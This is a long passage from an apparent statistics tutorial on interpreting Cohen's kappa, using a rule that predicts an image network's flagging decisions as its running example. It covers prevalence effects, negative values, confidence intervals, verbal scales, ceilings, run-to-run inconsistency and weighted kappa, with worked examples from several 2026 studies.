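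Others hold that kappa should fall when one class is rare, because the raters are then less successful at telling the classes apart. The statistician Werner Vach took this position in a 2005 article, "The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter". Vach and Gerke (2023) later argued that Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that stays high when one class is rare, is no substitute for kappa because the two respond to prevalence in completely different ways.

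In a blog post, Gwet (2013) accuses Kraemer and colleagues, who had denied that the paradox is a paradox, of having "only made excuses" for kappa by blaming the distribution of subjects. He also calls "demagogic" a defence by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, who imagined a manufacturer with a test for a rare disease. But Krippendorff's example is a good one, because a test that never detected the disease would still give the correct answer for almost everybody, and a buyer would be right to ignore that high accuracy.

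Gwet's own calculation can also support kappa. In its most extreme version, no case is positive, and each rater mistakenly says "yes" to 10% of cases, independently of the other. The raters agree on 82% of cases, which is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. That seems correct, since neither rater's answers help to predict the other's. Gwet would prefer a high value because the raters are accurate. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure accuracy, but it isn't a reason to say that their decisions are related.

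Erdmann and colleagues reach a similar interpretation, although they are mostly critical of kappa. They reject the idea of chance agreement as too ambiguous and suggest reading kappa as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between subjects. They say this reading explains much of kappa's paradoxical behaviour. If nearly all subjects are healthy, there is little real variation, so even a small error rate can produce most of the variation in the ratings. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* accepts that kappa is a relative measure but concludes that doctors should use a different measure, because they want to know how often a colleague would give the same diagnosis.

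Most of the dispute over prevalence is settled when a rule is tested against a network, because the network's decision is the standard and is available for every input. Doctors' ratings, by contrast, are attempts to detect an illness that the researcher often cannot observe. If the researcher treats kappa as an estimate of the doctors' accuracy, a change in kappa that comes only from prevalence is misleading. With a network, the researcher can directly calculate how well the rule does on each kind of image, which gives the 60% and the 93.3%. Erdmann and colleagues recommend doing this instead of calculating kappa whenever a reliable standard exists.

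Kappa then has a narrower use, describing how well the rule reproduces the network's decisions on a particular set of images. The defenders have the better argument for that use. At a base rate of 1%, the network does not flag 66 of the 72 images that the watermark rule flags, so anyone using the rule's flags to predict the network's would usually be wrong. A kappa of 0.13 reflects this much better than a raw agreement of 0.93. The critics are still right that kappas of 0.13 and 0.49 can't show which of two rules is better if they come from different sets of images.

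The table of three base rates assumes that the rule's two rates stay fixed when the mix of images changes. Uebersax pointed out that the criticisms of kappa's response to base rates made a similar assumption, based on one very specific model of how people make diagnoses. The table's assumption holds if someone changes the mix by adding or removing images at random from those that the network flags and those that it doesn't. It may well fail if the new images come from somewhere else. For example, a news agency's archive might have watermarks on 20% of the images that the network doesn't flag, instead of 6.7%. With the network's base rate still at 10%, the watermark rule's kappa would be 0.25 instead of 0.49.

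### Balanced test sets and deployment data

People who build test sets often choose the mix of cases. If a network flags only 1% of images in use, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten flagged images, so it is natural to collect more. If someone assembles 500 flagged and 500 unflagged images, the watermark rule has a kappa of 0.53 on that set. On the images the network processes in deployment, the same rule would have a kappa of 0.13.

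Textbooks give conflicting advice on rare decisions. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a university teaching page from 2003, recommends balancing the cases in a reliability study. It shows that with 90% agreement, kappa peaks at 0.80 when matches on yes and matches on no are equally common, and is still 0.76 when one is 2.6 times as common as the other. Small imbalances therefore make little difference.

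Erdmann and colleagues call balanced samples a mistake and insist on a random sample from the population in which people will use the test. Their numerical example is based on a study in *The Lancet* in which four doctors examined 24 patients for signs of lung disease. For one sign, kappa was 0.50, which would fit a sign present in 10% of patients and doctors who were right a little over 90% of the time. If the sign were present in only 1% of the patients the researchers had in mind, the same doctors would have a kappa of 0.10, and the study's value would be five times too high.

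Erdmann and colleagues are right if the kappa is meant to describe deployment, but a balanced set gives a more precise estimate. In their simulations of two raters and 100 cases, with a test that is right 95% of the time, the standard error of kappa is 0.04 when half of the cases are positive and 0.13 when 1% are. They also cite an example with 100 cases in which changing one rating lowers kappa from 1.0 to 0.66.

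Someone with a balanced test set can keep this advantage and still estimate kappa for deployment. The steps are:

1. On the balanced set, measure how often the rule matches the network's yeses and how often it matches its noes. For the watermark rule these are 60% and 93.3%.
2. Run the network on a random sample of deployment images to find its base rate there. This needs no labels and no rule, so the sample can be very large.
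3. Fill in the four cells that those rates would produce at the deployment base rate. At 1%, they are 6, 4, 66 and 924 per 1,000.
4. Calculate kappa from these cells, which gives 0.13.

The estimate depends on the assumption that flagged and unflagged images in the test set resemble those in deployment. Choosing "hard" or "typical" examples by hand breaks that assumption.

Test set designers usually balance the true labels, but kappa depends on the network's decisions, which may be less balanced. The network could answer "yes" on 70% of a set whose labels are half positive, so the base rate to report is the network's own rate of "yes" decisions.

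For the same reason, two kappas are comparable only when their base rates are similar. Suppose a second rule has a kappa of 0.30 on a network that flags 1% of its images. This is lower than the watermark rule's 0.49, but the watermark rule would reach only 0.13 at that base rate, so the second rule may well be the better description. Comparing two rules on the same network and the same images avoids most of this problem, because the network's base rate is the same for both. If one rule flags many more images than the other, that is a real difference between the rules, and the comparison should reflect it.

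### Studies with almost no variation

Some researchers don't report kappa when nearly every decision is the same. For *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) used a language model to write short explanations of why a hotel or a brand of coffee suited a customer. Two researchers checked whether the facts supported the environmental claims in 59 of the explanations, and almost all passed. The paper calls kappa "uninformative under such extreme skew" and reports only raw agreement, which was 98.3%.

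That percentage corresponds to one disagreement in 59 explanations. If both researchers judged the other 58 to be supported, kappa would be exactly 0. If they agreed that one of the 58 was unsupported, kappa would be 0.66. Kappa isn't very informative when it depends so heavily on one explanation, so it was reasonable to leave it out. The same two researchers also sorted 79 explanations by the persuasion technique each used. They agreed slightly less often, on 97.5%, but the explanations were spread over several categories and kappa was 0.97.

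Kappa is undefined when all the decisions on both sides are the same. This happens in one part of *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares the labels that two AI models gave to research papers. Every label in that part was the same by design, and the paper reports raw agreement and AC1 for it.

*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) still reports kappa in a similar situation. It compares 7,763 pairs of product-recommendation failures by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. More than 96% of each company's failures fell into the same category. Raw agreement was 95.1%, chance agreement was 93.0% and kappa was 0.29, which the authors call "more honest" than the raw figure. Kappa was more reliable here than it would have been for Halimeh and colleagues, because with thousands of cases even a rare category contains a few hundred.

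Dropping kappa is riskier when one of the "raters" is a rule. Halimeh and colleagues knew that both of their researchers had read the explanations, but a rule that always output "supported" would have had the same 98.3% agreement (58 of 59 cases) with a researcher who found one unsupported explanation. If a network has flagged only one or two images in a test set, a tester can't tell from raw agreement or kappa whether a rule predicts its flags. The tester needs a larger sample, and until one is available, the four counts are the most useful thing to publish.

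## What a value near or below zero shows

Kappa is below zero when a rule matches the network less often than an unrelated rule with the same base rates would. Very few real comparisons could reach −1, although descriptions of kappa often give its range as −1 to 1.

### The lowest possible value

Kappa can be −1 only if the network and the rule disagree on every input. With two possible decisions, each must also flag exactly half of the inputs, as Sahu and Demirtas (2024) prove in *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data*. For example, if the network flags 100 of 1,000 images and the rule flags the other 900, they disagree on every image, but chance agreement is only 0.18, so kappa is −0.18 / 0.82, or about −0.22.

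In the worked example, the network flags 100 images and the watermark rule flags 120. If they never flagged the same image, they would still agree on the 780 images that neither flagged. Raw agreement would be 0.78, and kappa would be (0.78 − 0.804) / 0.196, or −0.12, the lowest value this network could have with any rule that flags 120 images.

Sahu and Demirtas give a general formula. If the two base rates for "yes" are p₁ and p₂, and they add up to no more than 1, then

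lowest κ = −2p₁p₂ / (1 − p_e)

The lowest possible kappa is calculated from the base rates at which the network and the rule say "yes", or from their base rates for "no" if the "yes" rates add up to more than 1. When the network and the rule each flag 1% of images, the lowest possible kappa is −0.01.

According to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, Cohen proposed no correction for this lower limit, which he considered more complicated than the upper one. Readers therefore have to calculate the limit themselves, or they may mistake −0.12 for a nearly neutral result when it is the lowest possible score.

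A kappa slightly below zero does not necessarily show "systematic disagreement", although *Beyond Literacy* (2026), which predicts whether people will interpret a chart correctly, describes any negative value that way. *Exposía* (2026), which covers the assessment of students' research proposals, reports slightly negative values on two questions where almost every submission got the default label. The few exceptions happened to be on different submissions, which can easily occur by chance.

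Sample size helps to separate the two cases. Suppose the network flags 10 of 100 images and the rule, which looks for watermarks, flags 12. If we shuffle the rule's decisions among the images, about 26% of shuffles produce no shared flags, which gives a kappa of −0.12. With 1,000 images and the same base rates, fewer than one shuffle in 500,000 produces no shared flags. A kappa of −0.12 is weak evidence on 100 images, but on 1,000 it shows that the network flags images with watermarks less often than other images.

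### Reversing the rule

A clearly negative kappa means the rule tends to output "yes" where the network outputs "no". The explanation may have the right feature but the wrong direction. Or the tester may have miscoded the outputs, for example by reading the network's 1 as "flag" when it means "keep".

Suppose the network and a rule each flag 500 of 1,000 images and agree on only 200. Kappa is −0.6. The reversed rule, which flags every image the original doesn't, agrees with the network on the other 800. Its kappa is 0.6.

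Reversing helps much less when one decision is rare. It turns every match into a mismatch, so raw agreement becomes 1 − p_o and chance agreement becomes 1 − p_e. The new kappa is

κ (reversed rule) = (p_e − p_o) / p_e

Reversing a watermark rule that never flags the same image as the network gives a kappa of (0.804 − 0.78) / 0.804, or 0.03. The reversed rule flags all 880 images without a watermark. These include the 100 that the network flags, but the rule doesn't distinguish them from the other 780. The network's flagged images all lack a watermark, but that isn't enough to predict the flags.

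The original rule and its reverse contain the same information, so their correlations with the model's decisions differ only in sign, at −0.12 for the original and 0.12 for the reverse. Sahu and Demirtas show that, for two decisions, kappa equals the correlation multiplied by a factor that depends only on the base rates and is never more than 1. The factor is 0.99 for a rule that flags 120 images and 0.24 for one that flags 880.

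Someone who reverses a rule after seeing a negative kappa has fitted the rule to the network's decisions, so the reversed rule needs a test on new images.

### Five causes of a value near zero

Each row of this table has a kappa close to zero for a different reason. The last row covers 30 images and the others cover 1,000.

| | Both yes | Network only | Rule only | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
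| Unrelated rule | 12 | 88 | 108 | 792 | 0 |
| Nearly constant rule | 3 | 97 | 2 | 898 | 0.05 |
| Wrong cutoff | 100 | 0 | 800 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Opposite effects in two halves | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Watermark rule, small sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 27 | −0.05 |

**The rule carries no information.** The network flags 10% of the images that the unrelated rule flags (12 of 120) and 10% of those that it doesn't (88 of 880), so knowing the rule's decision doesn't help predict the network's. The tester can check for this by comparing the two percentages. With two classes, kappa is exactly 0 only when they are equal. But the percentages can be equal in the whole sample and still differ within parts of it, so the tester should make this diagnosis only after ruling out the other four.

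*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also reports a near-zero kappa, 0.015, but for a different kind of comparison. It compares circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers pick out to explain its behaviour, by whether they were right on the same examples.

**The rule is constant or nearly so.** A rule that always answers "no" has a kappa of exactly zero, and one that flags only five images would reach just 0.09 even if the network flagged all five. The rule's base rate, the share of images it flags, reveals this problem. An example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* compares two observers with the same rater. One always answers "no", and the other gives both answers but independently of the rater's. Neither agrees with the rater beyond chance, and only their base rates distinguish the two failures.

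A nearly constant rule may still be partly right. In the table, the network flags three of the five images that the rule flags, whereas it would flag only one in ten of the images flagged by an unrelated rule. The rule may describe one uncommon reason for flagging an image and miss the more common ones.

Some software won't calculate kappa for a constant rule. *The FREQ Procedure*, the documentation for part of the SAS statistics package, explains that the program skips agreement statistics when one rater never uses a category. The program will calculate kappa if the user adds the missing category with a weight of zero.

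**The cutoff is wrong.** Many rules calculate a score, such as the size of the watermark, and flag an image if its score is above some cutoff. Suppose the network's 100 flagged images have the highest scores, but the cutoff is so low that the rule flags 900. Raw agreement is 0.20, chance agreement is 0.18 and kappa is 0.02. If we raise the cutoff so that the rule flags 500 images, kappa is 0.20. With 200 flagged it is 0.62, and with 100 it is 1.

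One check is to set the cutoff so that the rule flags as many images as the network does, then recalculate kappa on images that weren't used to choose the cutoff. Another is to compare kappa with the highest value that the base rates allow. Here the maximum is also 0.02, so the rule did as well as any rule that flags 900 images could. This comparison can mislead when a rule gives almost every image the same answer. An unrelated rule that flagged 999 of the 1,000 images would have a 90% chance of reaching its maximum kappa.

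In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, two of the three automated classifiers had a kappa of 0.06 on one type of hint. The more lenient of the two labeled 97% of cases faithful and the stricter one 54%. With those base rates, kappa can't exceed 0.064. If the classifiers were unrelated, about 30 cases would have been labeled faithful by only the stricter one, but there were two. So the low kappa comes almost entirely from a difference in strictness. According to the paper, the lenient classifier can accept a mere mention of the hint, while the strict one checks whether the answer depended on it.

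On another type of hint, kappa was a little higher, at 0.11, but the highest value possible given the base rates was 0.40. Making one classifier stricter would not remove most of the disagreement, because the two often chose different cases.

**Opposite effects cancel.** Suppose half of the 1,000 images are photographs and half are drawings, and the network and the rule each flag 250 of each kind. They agree on 400 of the 500 photographs, which gives a kappa of 0.6, but on only 100 of the 500 drawings, which gives −0.6. Across all 1,000 images they agree on 500, so kappa is 0. The rule still predicts the network's decisions fairly well in both halves if we reverse it for drawings.

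Calculating kappa separately for each kind of image shows whether agreement differs between them. SAS describes a test of whether several kappas are equal. The test squares each kappa's distance from their weighted average, divides the square by that kappa's variance and adds up the results. For the photographs and drawings the total is about 560, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Trying many ways of dividing the images will produce some differences by chance, so it is best to choose the groups in advance.

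Strong effects can cancel completely only if the decisions are fairly balanced. With the worked example's base rates in both halves, the pooled kappa is the average of the two halves' kappas, and neither can be below −0.12. If the watermark rule's kappa were still 0.49 on photographs, the pooled kappa could not be below 0.18.

With three or more classes, above-chance agreement on one class can also cancel below-chance agreement on others. Suppose a network sorts 900 images equally into cats, dogs and horses. A rule matches it on every cat but calls every dog a horse and every horse a dog. The two agree on a third of the images, the share expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Yet the network's label can always be worked out from the rule's. The full table of counts shows the swap, and correcting the two labels raises kappa to 1.

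**The sample is too small.** The watermark rule has a kappa of 0.49 on 1,000 images. A sample of 30 images from the same source has about a 16% chance of containing none that both the network and the rule flag. Kappa will then be zero or negative, or undefined if there are no flags at all. In the table's last row, raw agreement is still 0.90 because the network and the rule both leave 27 of the 30 images unflagged. The confidence interval, the range of values that the data reasonably support, can be used to check for this problem.

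Wonders of Biostatistics' *Agreement and the kappa statistic* (2012) gives a larger example, in which two tests for a learning disability agree on 55 of 100 children. Kappa is 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.28, so the two tests could be unrelated or weakly related. If the proportions stayed the same, the study would need about 570 children for the interval to exclude zero.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

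Another 1,000 images would give different counts, and the standard error measures how much kappa would typically vary between such samples.

Cohen's 1960 formula for the standard error of kappa was wrong because it assumed that the raters' totals were fixed and also that the counts in the cells varied in a way that fixed totals don't allow. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt corrected it in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (1969) and showed that the old formula usually gave too large a standard error. In their example of 200 cases, the standard error falls from 0.062 to 0.054.

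The corrected formula for n inputs is

standard error = √[(A + B − C) / n] / (1 − p_e)

A = the sum over matching cells of p_ii × [1 − (p_i. + p_.i)(1 − κ)]²

B = (1 − κ)² × the sum over mismatching cells of p_ij × (p_.i + p_j.)²

C = [κ − p_e(1 − κ)]²

Here p_ij is the share of inputs that the network puts in class i and the rule puts in class j. The network's base rate for class i is p_i., and the rule's is p_.i. For the watermark rule, A is 0.0544, B is 0.0258 and C is 0.0063, so the standard error is √(0.0739 / 1,000) / 0.196, or 0.044. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.40 to 0.58.

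With 100 images in the same proportions, the standard error is 0.139 and the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.76. That is enough to show that the rule is related to the model's decisions, but not to tell whether the match is weak or fairly strong.

*Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa* (Cantor, 1996) rearranges the formula to find the number of cases needed. For a kappa of about 0.5 and a standard error of 0.05, about 300 cases are enough if each rater says "yes" half of the time, but about 830 are needed if each says "yes" 10% of the time. Researchers often use too few cases. Erdmann and colleagues found that many published agreement studies have margins of error so wide that the results are of little use.

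The *bootstrap* estimates the same uncertainty without a formula. A program draws 1,000 images at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back before the next draw, so some images appear several times and others not at all. It calculates kappa for this new sample and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the watermark rule, this interval should be close to the formula's, because all four counts are reasonably large.

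### Testing whether kappa differs from zero

Fleiss and colleagues give a second standard error formula for testing whether kappa is zero, because kappa varies by a different amount when two sets of decisions are unrelated. For the worked example, this standard error is 0.031, so an unrelated rule with the same base rates would usually score between −0.06 and 0.06 on 1,000 images. The watermark rule's kappa of 0.49 is more than 15 standard errors above zero.

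On 100 images, the same calculation gives a range of about −0.19 to 0.19. The lower end is impossible because kappa can't fall below −0.12 with these base rates. The formula relies on a symmetrical bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few flags.

A *permutation test* avoids this problem by shuffling the rule's decisions among the images many times and counting how often kappa is at least as high as the observed value. With 100 images, the watermark rule and the network would share six flags, and only about one shuffle in 8,000 would produce at least six. For two classes, this probability can be calculated exactly.

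The permutation test detects a relationship only if it shows up in the pooled counts. It would detect nothing in the example of photographs and drawings, where 1,000 images give a narrow interval of −0.06 to 0.06. A statistically significant kappa can also be too small to matter. On 100,000 images with the worked example's base rates, a kappa of 0.02 would be about six standard errors above zero, but the rule would be nearly useless as a description of the network.

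All these methods assume the images are independent, so ten frames from one video shouldn't count as ten separate images. For example, *Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of designing RNA molecules on 951 paired results from only 60 design targets. Treating the results as independent gave a p-value of 5 × 10⁻³⁷, while a permutation test that kept related targets together gave 5 × 10⁻⁵. For kappa, the equivalent is to resample or shuffle whole groups of related images.

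### Two cases from 2026

Chen and colleagues also used kappa to test whether three programs made independent predictions of how RNA folds. They ran the programs on 80 natural RNA molecules with known pseudoknots, which are folds whose paired sections cross. They counted a prediction as "yes" if it recovered the known crossing. pKiss did so for 20% of the molecules, ShapeKnots for 11% and ProbKnot for 4% (three molecules).

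Kappa was 0.673 for pKiss and ShapeKnots, with an interval of 0.422 to 0.875. The two pairs that included ProbKnot had kappas of 0.270 (0.000 to 0.524) and 0.117 (−0.074 to 0.421). ProbKnot gave only three "yes" answers, too few to determine kappa well, so Chen and colleagues do not conclude that its answers are nearly independent of the other programs' answers.

The counts follow from the published rates and kappas. The kappa of 0.117 is for ProbKnot and ShapeKnots, and the answer was "yes" from both for only one molecule. With no shared "yes", kappa would have been −0.06, and with two it would have been 0.29. Shuffling their answers at random would produce at least one shared "yes" about 30% of the time.

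The kappa of 0.270 is for ProbKnot and pKiss. It is the highest value their base rates allow, because pKiss also gave a "yes" for all three molecules that ProbKnot did. Fewer than 1% of shuffles would produce this overlap, although the interval reaches down to zero. If the interval came from a bootstrap, that could explain the zero, since about 5% of resamples would contain none of the three molecules, making ProbKnot a constant rule with a kappa of zero. With so few "yes" answers, the permutation test is the better guide to whether the two programs are related.

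The other case has a negative kappa. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments. Two tax-law experts rated the model's output for 28 issues on a scale from 1 to 5. For the form of the summaries, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was −0.11.

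Weighting made no difference here because every disagreement was the same size. The figures fit a table in which both experts gave 22 summaries a 5, one expert gave a 4 to two of the others, and the second expert gave a 4 to the remaining four. If so, −0.11 is the lowest kappa possible with those totals, but about 73% of random shuffles of the scores would give the same result. If the experts had both given a 4 to one of the same summaries, with the totals unchanged, kappa would have been 0.26.

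Piccioli and colleagues call this a textbook case of the kappa paradox, and they prefer a coefficient that stays high when most ratings are the same. They are right that −0.11 doesn't show that the experts held opposing views. But the 78.6% doesn't show that they could agree on which summaries were slightly worse, and 28 issues are too few to tell. The same experts' ratings of legal language varied more, and weighted kappa, with the heavier penalty for large disagreements, was 0.74. On another question both experts gave every issue a 5, so kappa was undefined.

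## What a moderate value shows

The watermark rule's kappa of 0.49 is clearly above 0 and below 1, but it is harder to say whether that makes the rule a good description of the network. Many researchers answer such questions by looking up the value in a published scale.

### Verbal scales

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives the best-known scale for interpreting kappa. *Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012) gives a stricter one.

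| Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|
| Below 0: poor | |
| 0.00–0.20: slight | 0–0.20: none |
| 0.21–0.40: fair | 0.21–0.39: minimal |
| 0.41–0.60: moderate | 0.40–0.59: weak |
| 0.61–0.80: substantial | 0.60–0.79: moderate |
| 0.81–1.00: almost perfect | 0.80–0.90: strong; above 0.90: almost perfect |

Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording for a single example, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. They called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary", gave no evidence for the cut points, and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 48% of 69 from New Orleans. Kappa calculated from those tables is 0.21 for Winnipeg and 0.30 for New Orleans, both "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

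McHugh considers this scale too lenient for health research and treats any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate. McHugh bases the stricter labels on kappa squared, which is used, by analogy with correlation coefficients, to estimate how much of the data is reliable. But the analogy fails in McHugh's own example, where two raters agree on 209 of 222 cases and kappa is about 0.86. Kappa squared is then 0.74, which would mean that about a quarter of the data is unreliable, although the raters disagree on only 6% of cases. For the watermark rule, kappa squared is 0.24, although 90% of the rule's decisions match the network's.

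Computational linguists have mostly used cutoffs from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, which accepts values above 0.8 and allows tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 cutoff to a remark that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is lower. According to Di Eugenio and Glass, the field adopted these cutoffs "without question", although Krippendorff called them only a plausible standard. Artstein and Poesio report that he later described 0.8 as "a pretty low standard".

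A kappa of 0.49 is "moderate" on one scale, "weak" on another, and too low for even a tentative conclusion on a third. Small technical choices, such as which coefficient to use, can also move a result across a boundary. Di Eugenio and Glass give an example in which Cohen's kappa is 0.672 and Scott's pi is 0.663, on either side of the 0.67 boundary.

A label such as "moderate" also doesn't show sampling error. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Agreement was 0.20, which the paper calls "slight", but the 90% interval ran from −0.16 ("poor") to 0.57 ("moderate"). The paper sensibly puts more weight on the interval, which includes zero, than on the label.

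### Using a human scale to judge a rule

Even for human raters, the same kappa can reflect very different levels of accuracy. Bakeman (2022), in *KappaAcc*, argues that no single value is acceptable in every study, because kappa depends on the number of categories and how common each one is. He recommends asking how accurate two simulated raters would have to be to produce the observed kappa, assuming they are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. A kappa of 0.49 requires 85% accuracy with two equally common categories, but only 73% with ten. With two categories split 11% to 89%, it requires about 92%.

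The network's decisions are available as the standard for judging a rule, so the comparison doesn't need simulated raters. But if "moderate" has no fixed meaning for agreement between people, it is unlikely to have one for agreement between a rule and a network.

Krippendorff's argument for 0.8 also assumed that raters disagree at random. Reidsma and Carletta tested what happens when they don't. They simulated 3,000 cases in which a feature helped to predict one of five labels, added rater errors to the labels, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the cases. When the errors were random, the network learned to ignore many of them and scored higher against the true labels than against the labels with errors. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, which made its score on test data with the same errors misleadingly high. This could happen even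 with a kappa above 0.8 if the feature was only weakly related to the labels.

Mismatches between a rule and a network are usually more systematic than random, because many may come from one kind of image that the rule handles badly. A kappa of 0.49 could mean that the rule fails on scattered images or that it fails on every drawing.

It is more useful to compare kappa with the values that similar pairs of raters reach on the same task. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared language models' verdicts on proposed scientific formulas with the majority view of five experts. Kappa was between 0.77 and 0.84 for three kinds of judgement, and each value was within the range for pairs of experts.

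Low values can look better after such a comparison. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.13 between image networks and monkeys, whose decisions the researchers inferred with a fitted classifier. That is "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, but kappa between the monkeys themselves was only 0.22.

A fixed threshold can still be useful if researchers choose it before they see the result. Biloš and colleagues require a kappa of at least 0.8 for a rule, which prevents a tester from deciding afterwards that 0.49 is good enough. But the threshold reflects how close a copy they want, and its resemblance to a standard for human raters doesn't make it more authoritative.

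### Three rules with the same kappa

Suppose someone tests two more explanations on the same 1,000 images. One is that the network flags images with a watermark across the centre, and the other is that it flags any image containing text.

| | Both yes | Network only | Rule only | Neither | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 60 | 40 | 60 | 840 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Central watermark | 35 | 65 | 0 | 900 | 0.935 | 0.49 |
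| Any text | 100 | 0 | 155 | 745 | 0.845 | 0.49 |

The central-watermark rule is a sufficient but not necessary condition for the network to flag an image, because the network flags every image with a central watermark but also 65 images without one. The text rule is necessary but not sufficient, because every image the network flags contains text, but so do 155 images it doesn't flag. The original watermark rule is neither necessary nor sufficient.

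The two rules have equal kappas because each makes about 51% of the mismatches expected by chance. The central-watermark rule has 65 mismatches, but an unrelated rule that also flagged 35 images would have only 128. The text rule has 155, while an unrelated rule that also flagged 255 images would have 304.

These rules are useful for predicting the network's decisions in different ways. The network flagged every image that met the central-watermark rule and no image that failed the text rule. It flagged only half of the images that met the original rule. These patterns could still have exceptions on new images. With only 35 centrally watermarked images, for example, the data can't rule out that the network would leave as many as 8% of such images unflagged.

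The rules also need different changes. The central-watermark rule needs an "or" clause, such as "or a logo in the corner", to catch more images. The text rule needs an "and" clause, such as "and the text is partly transparent", to exclude some images. The original rule probably needs both.

### The ceiling set by base rates

Unequal base rates limit the watermark rule's kappa to 0.90. For two decisions, the general formula for this ceiling is

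highest κ = 1 − (difference between the base rates) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa for each of the other two rules equals its ceiling of 0.49. Dividing kappa by its ceiling would give both of those rules a score of 1 and the watermark rule a score of 0.55.

Dividing kappa by the maximum that the two flagging rates allow can help when an explanation doesn't specify a cutoff, for example when it claims only that the network responds to the amount of text. The text rule's adjusted score of 1 means that all its mismatches are in one direction, so a stricter cutoff might remove many of them, unless the network also flags images with very little text.

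Dividing kappa by its ceiling is misleading when the base rate is part of the claim. "The network flags an image when it contains text" implies 255 flags, and 155 of them are wrong. A rule that flagged only one image would also have an adjusted score of 1 if the network flagged that image, although its ordinary kappa would be only 0.02. Reporting the unadjusted kappa alongside its ceiling is safer.

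### When the network disagrees with itself

The calculations so far assume that the network always gives the same decision for the same input. Language models often don't, because they usually choose their words partly at random.

*Consistent but Biased* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that decided how to treat patients. The chair of each group had one of several personalities, and each version ruled on the same 20 cases three times. With a neutral chair, all three rulings matched in 50% of cases. With an "avoidant" chair they matched in 90%, but mostly because nearly every ruling was the same, so 86% would have matched by chance. Kappa between runs, calculated with a version for more than two raters, was 0.31 with both chairs. With so few cases, the neutral chair's 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.58.

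People can also be inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. McHugh cites a study of bone-density X-rays in which the reliability of individuals' repeated readings ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

A fixed rule can't predict random changes in the network's decisions from one run to the next, so these changes limit its kappa. The rule can still agree with a run better than a second run would, because it doesn't add random variation of its own. If the runs are independent, the rule's highest possible kappa is the square root of the kappa between two runs.

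Suppose a network flags each of 100 images on 80% of runs and each of the other 900 on about 2% of runs, so that it flags 100 images per run on average. Two runs will disagree on about 71 images, which gives a kappa of 0.60. A rule that always flags the first 100 images will disagree with a run on about 40, which gives a kappa of 0.78, the square root of 0.60. This is the highest kappa a fixed rule can reach with this network. The watermark rule's 0.49 would look better compared with that limit than with 1. If the clinical system's true agreement between runs were 0.31, no fixed rule could exceed about 0.56.

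A tester can measure the network's self-agreement by running it at least twice on every input. Taking the majority decision over several runs often gives a more stable set of decisions to compare with the rule. Kappa then measures how well the rule matches the network's usual decision, which may differ from how well it matches any single run.

### Weighted kappa

Some networks give grades instead of yes-or-no answers, such as a risk level from 1 to 4. Ordinary kappa treats a 1 and a 2 as just as different as a 1 and a 4. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses. Each disagreement gets a weight, and

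weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

With linear weights, gaps of one, two and three grades count as 1, 2 and 3. Quadratic weights square the gap, so the same disagreements count as 1, 4 and 9. A researcher can also ignore small gaps. If we count neighbouring grades as agreement in Landis and Koch's Winnipeg data, kappa rises from 0.21 to 0.60, from the bottom of the "fair" range to the top of the "moderate" range.

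A reliability check from 2026 shows how much depends on this choice. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated how ready various methods of governing AI systems were for use, on a scale from 1 (deployable now) to 4 (speculative). A second person independently rated seven of them. The two gave the same rating to five and differed by one point on the others. The published results fit this table:

| | Second rater: 1 | Second rater: 2 | Second rater: 3 |
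|---|---|---|---|
| **Ansari: 1** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Ansari: 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ansari: 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| Weights | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4.29 | 0.53 |
| Linear | 2 | 5.43 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 7.71 | 0.74 |

The observed disagreement is 2 in every row because the two people's ratings differed by one point both times they disagreed. Weighting raises kappa here only by increasing the expected disagreement, since some chance pairings would be two points apart. The same ratings therefore go from "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

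Changing one rating would affect kappa almost as much. If the raters had agreed on one more method, the quadratic value would have risen from 0.74 to 0.87 and the unweighted value from 0.53 to 0.73. Ansari chose quadratic weights before comparing the ratings. All three values are in an appendix, with a warning about the small sample, but the abstract gives only the quadratic value.

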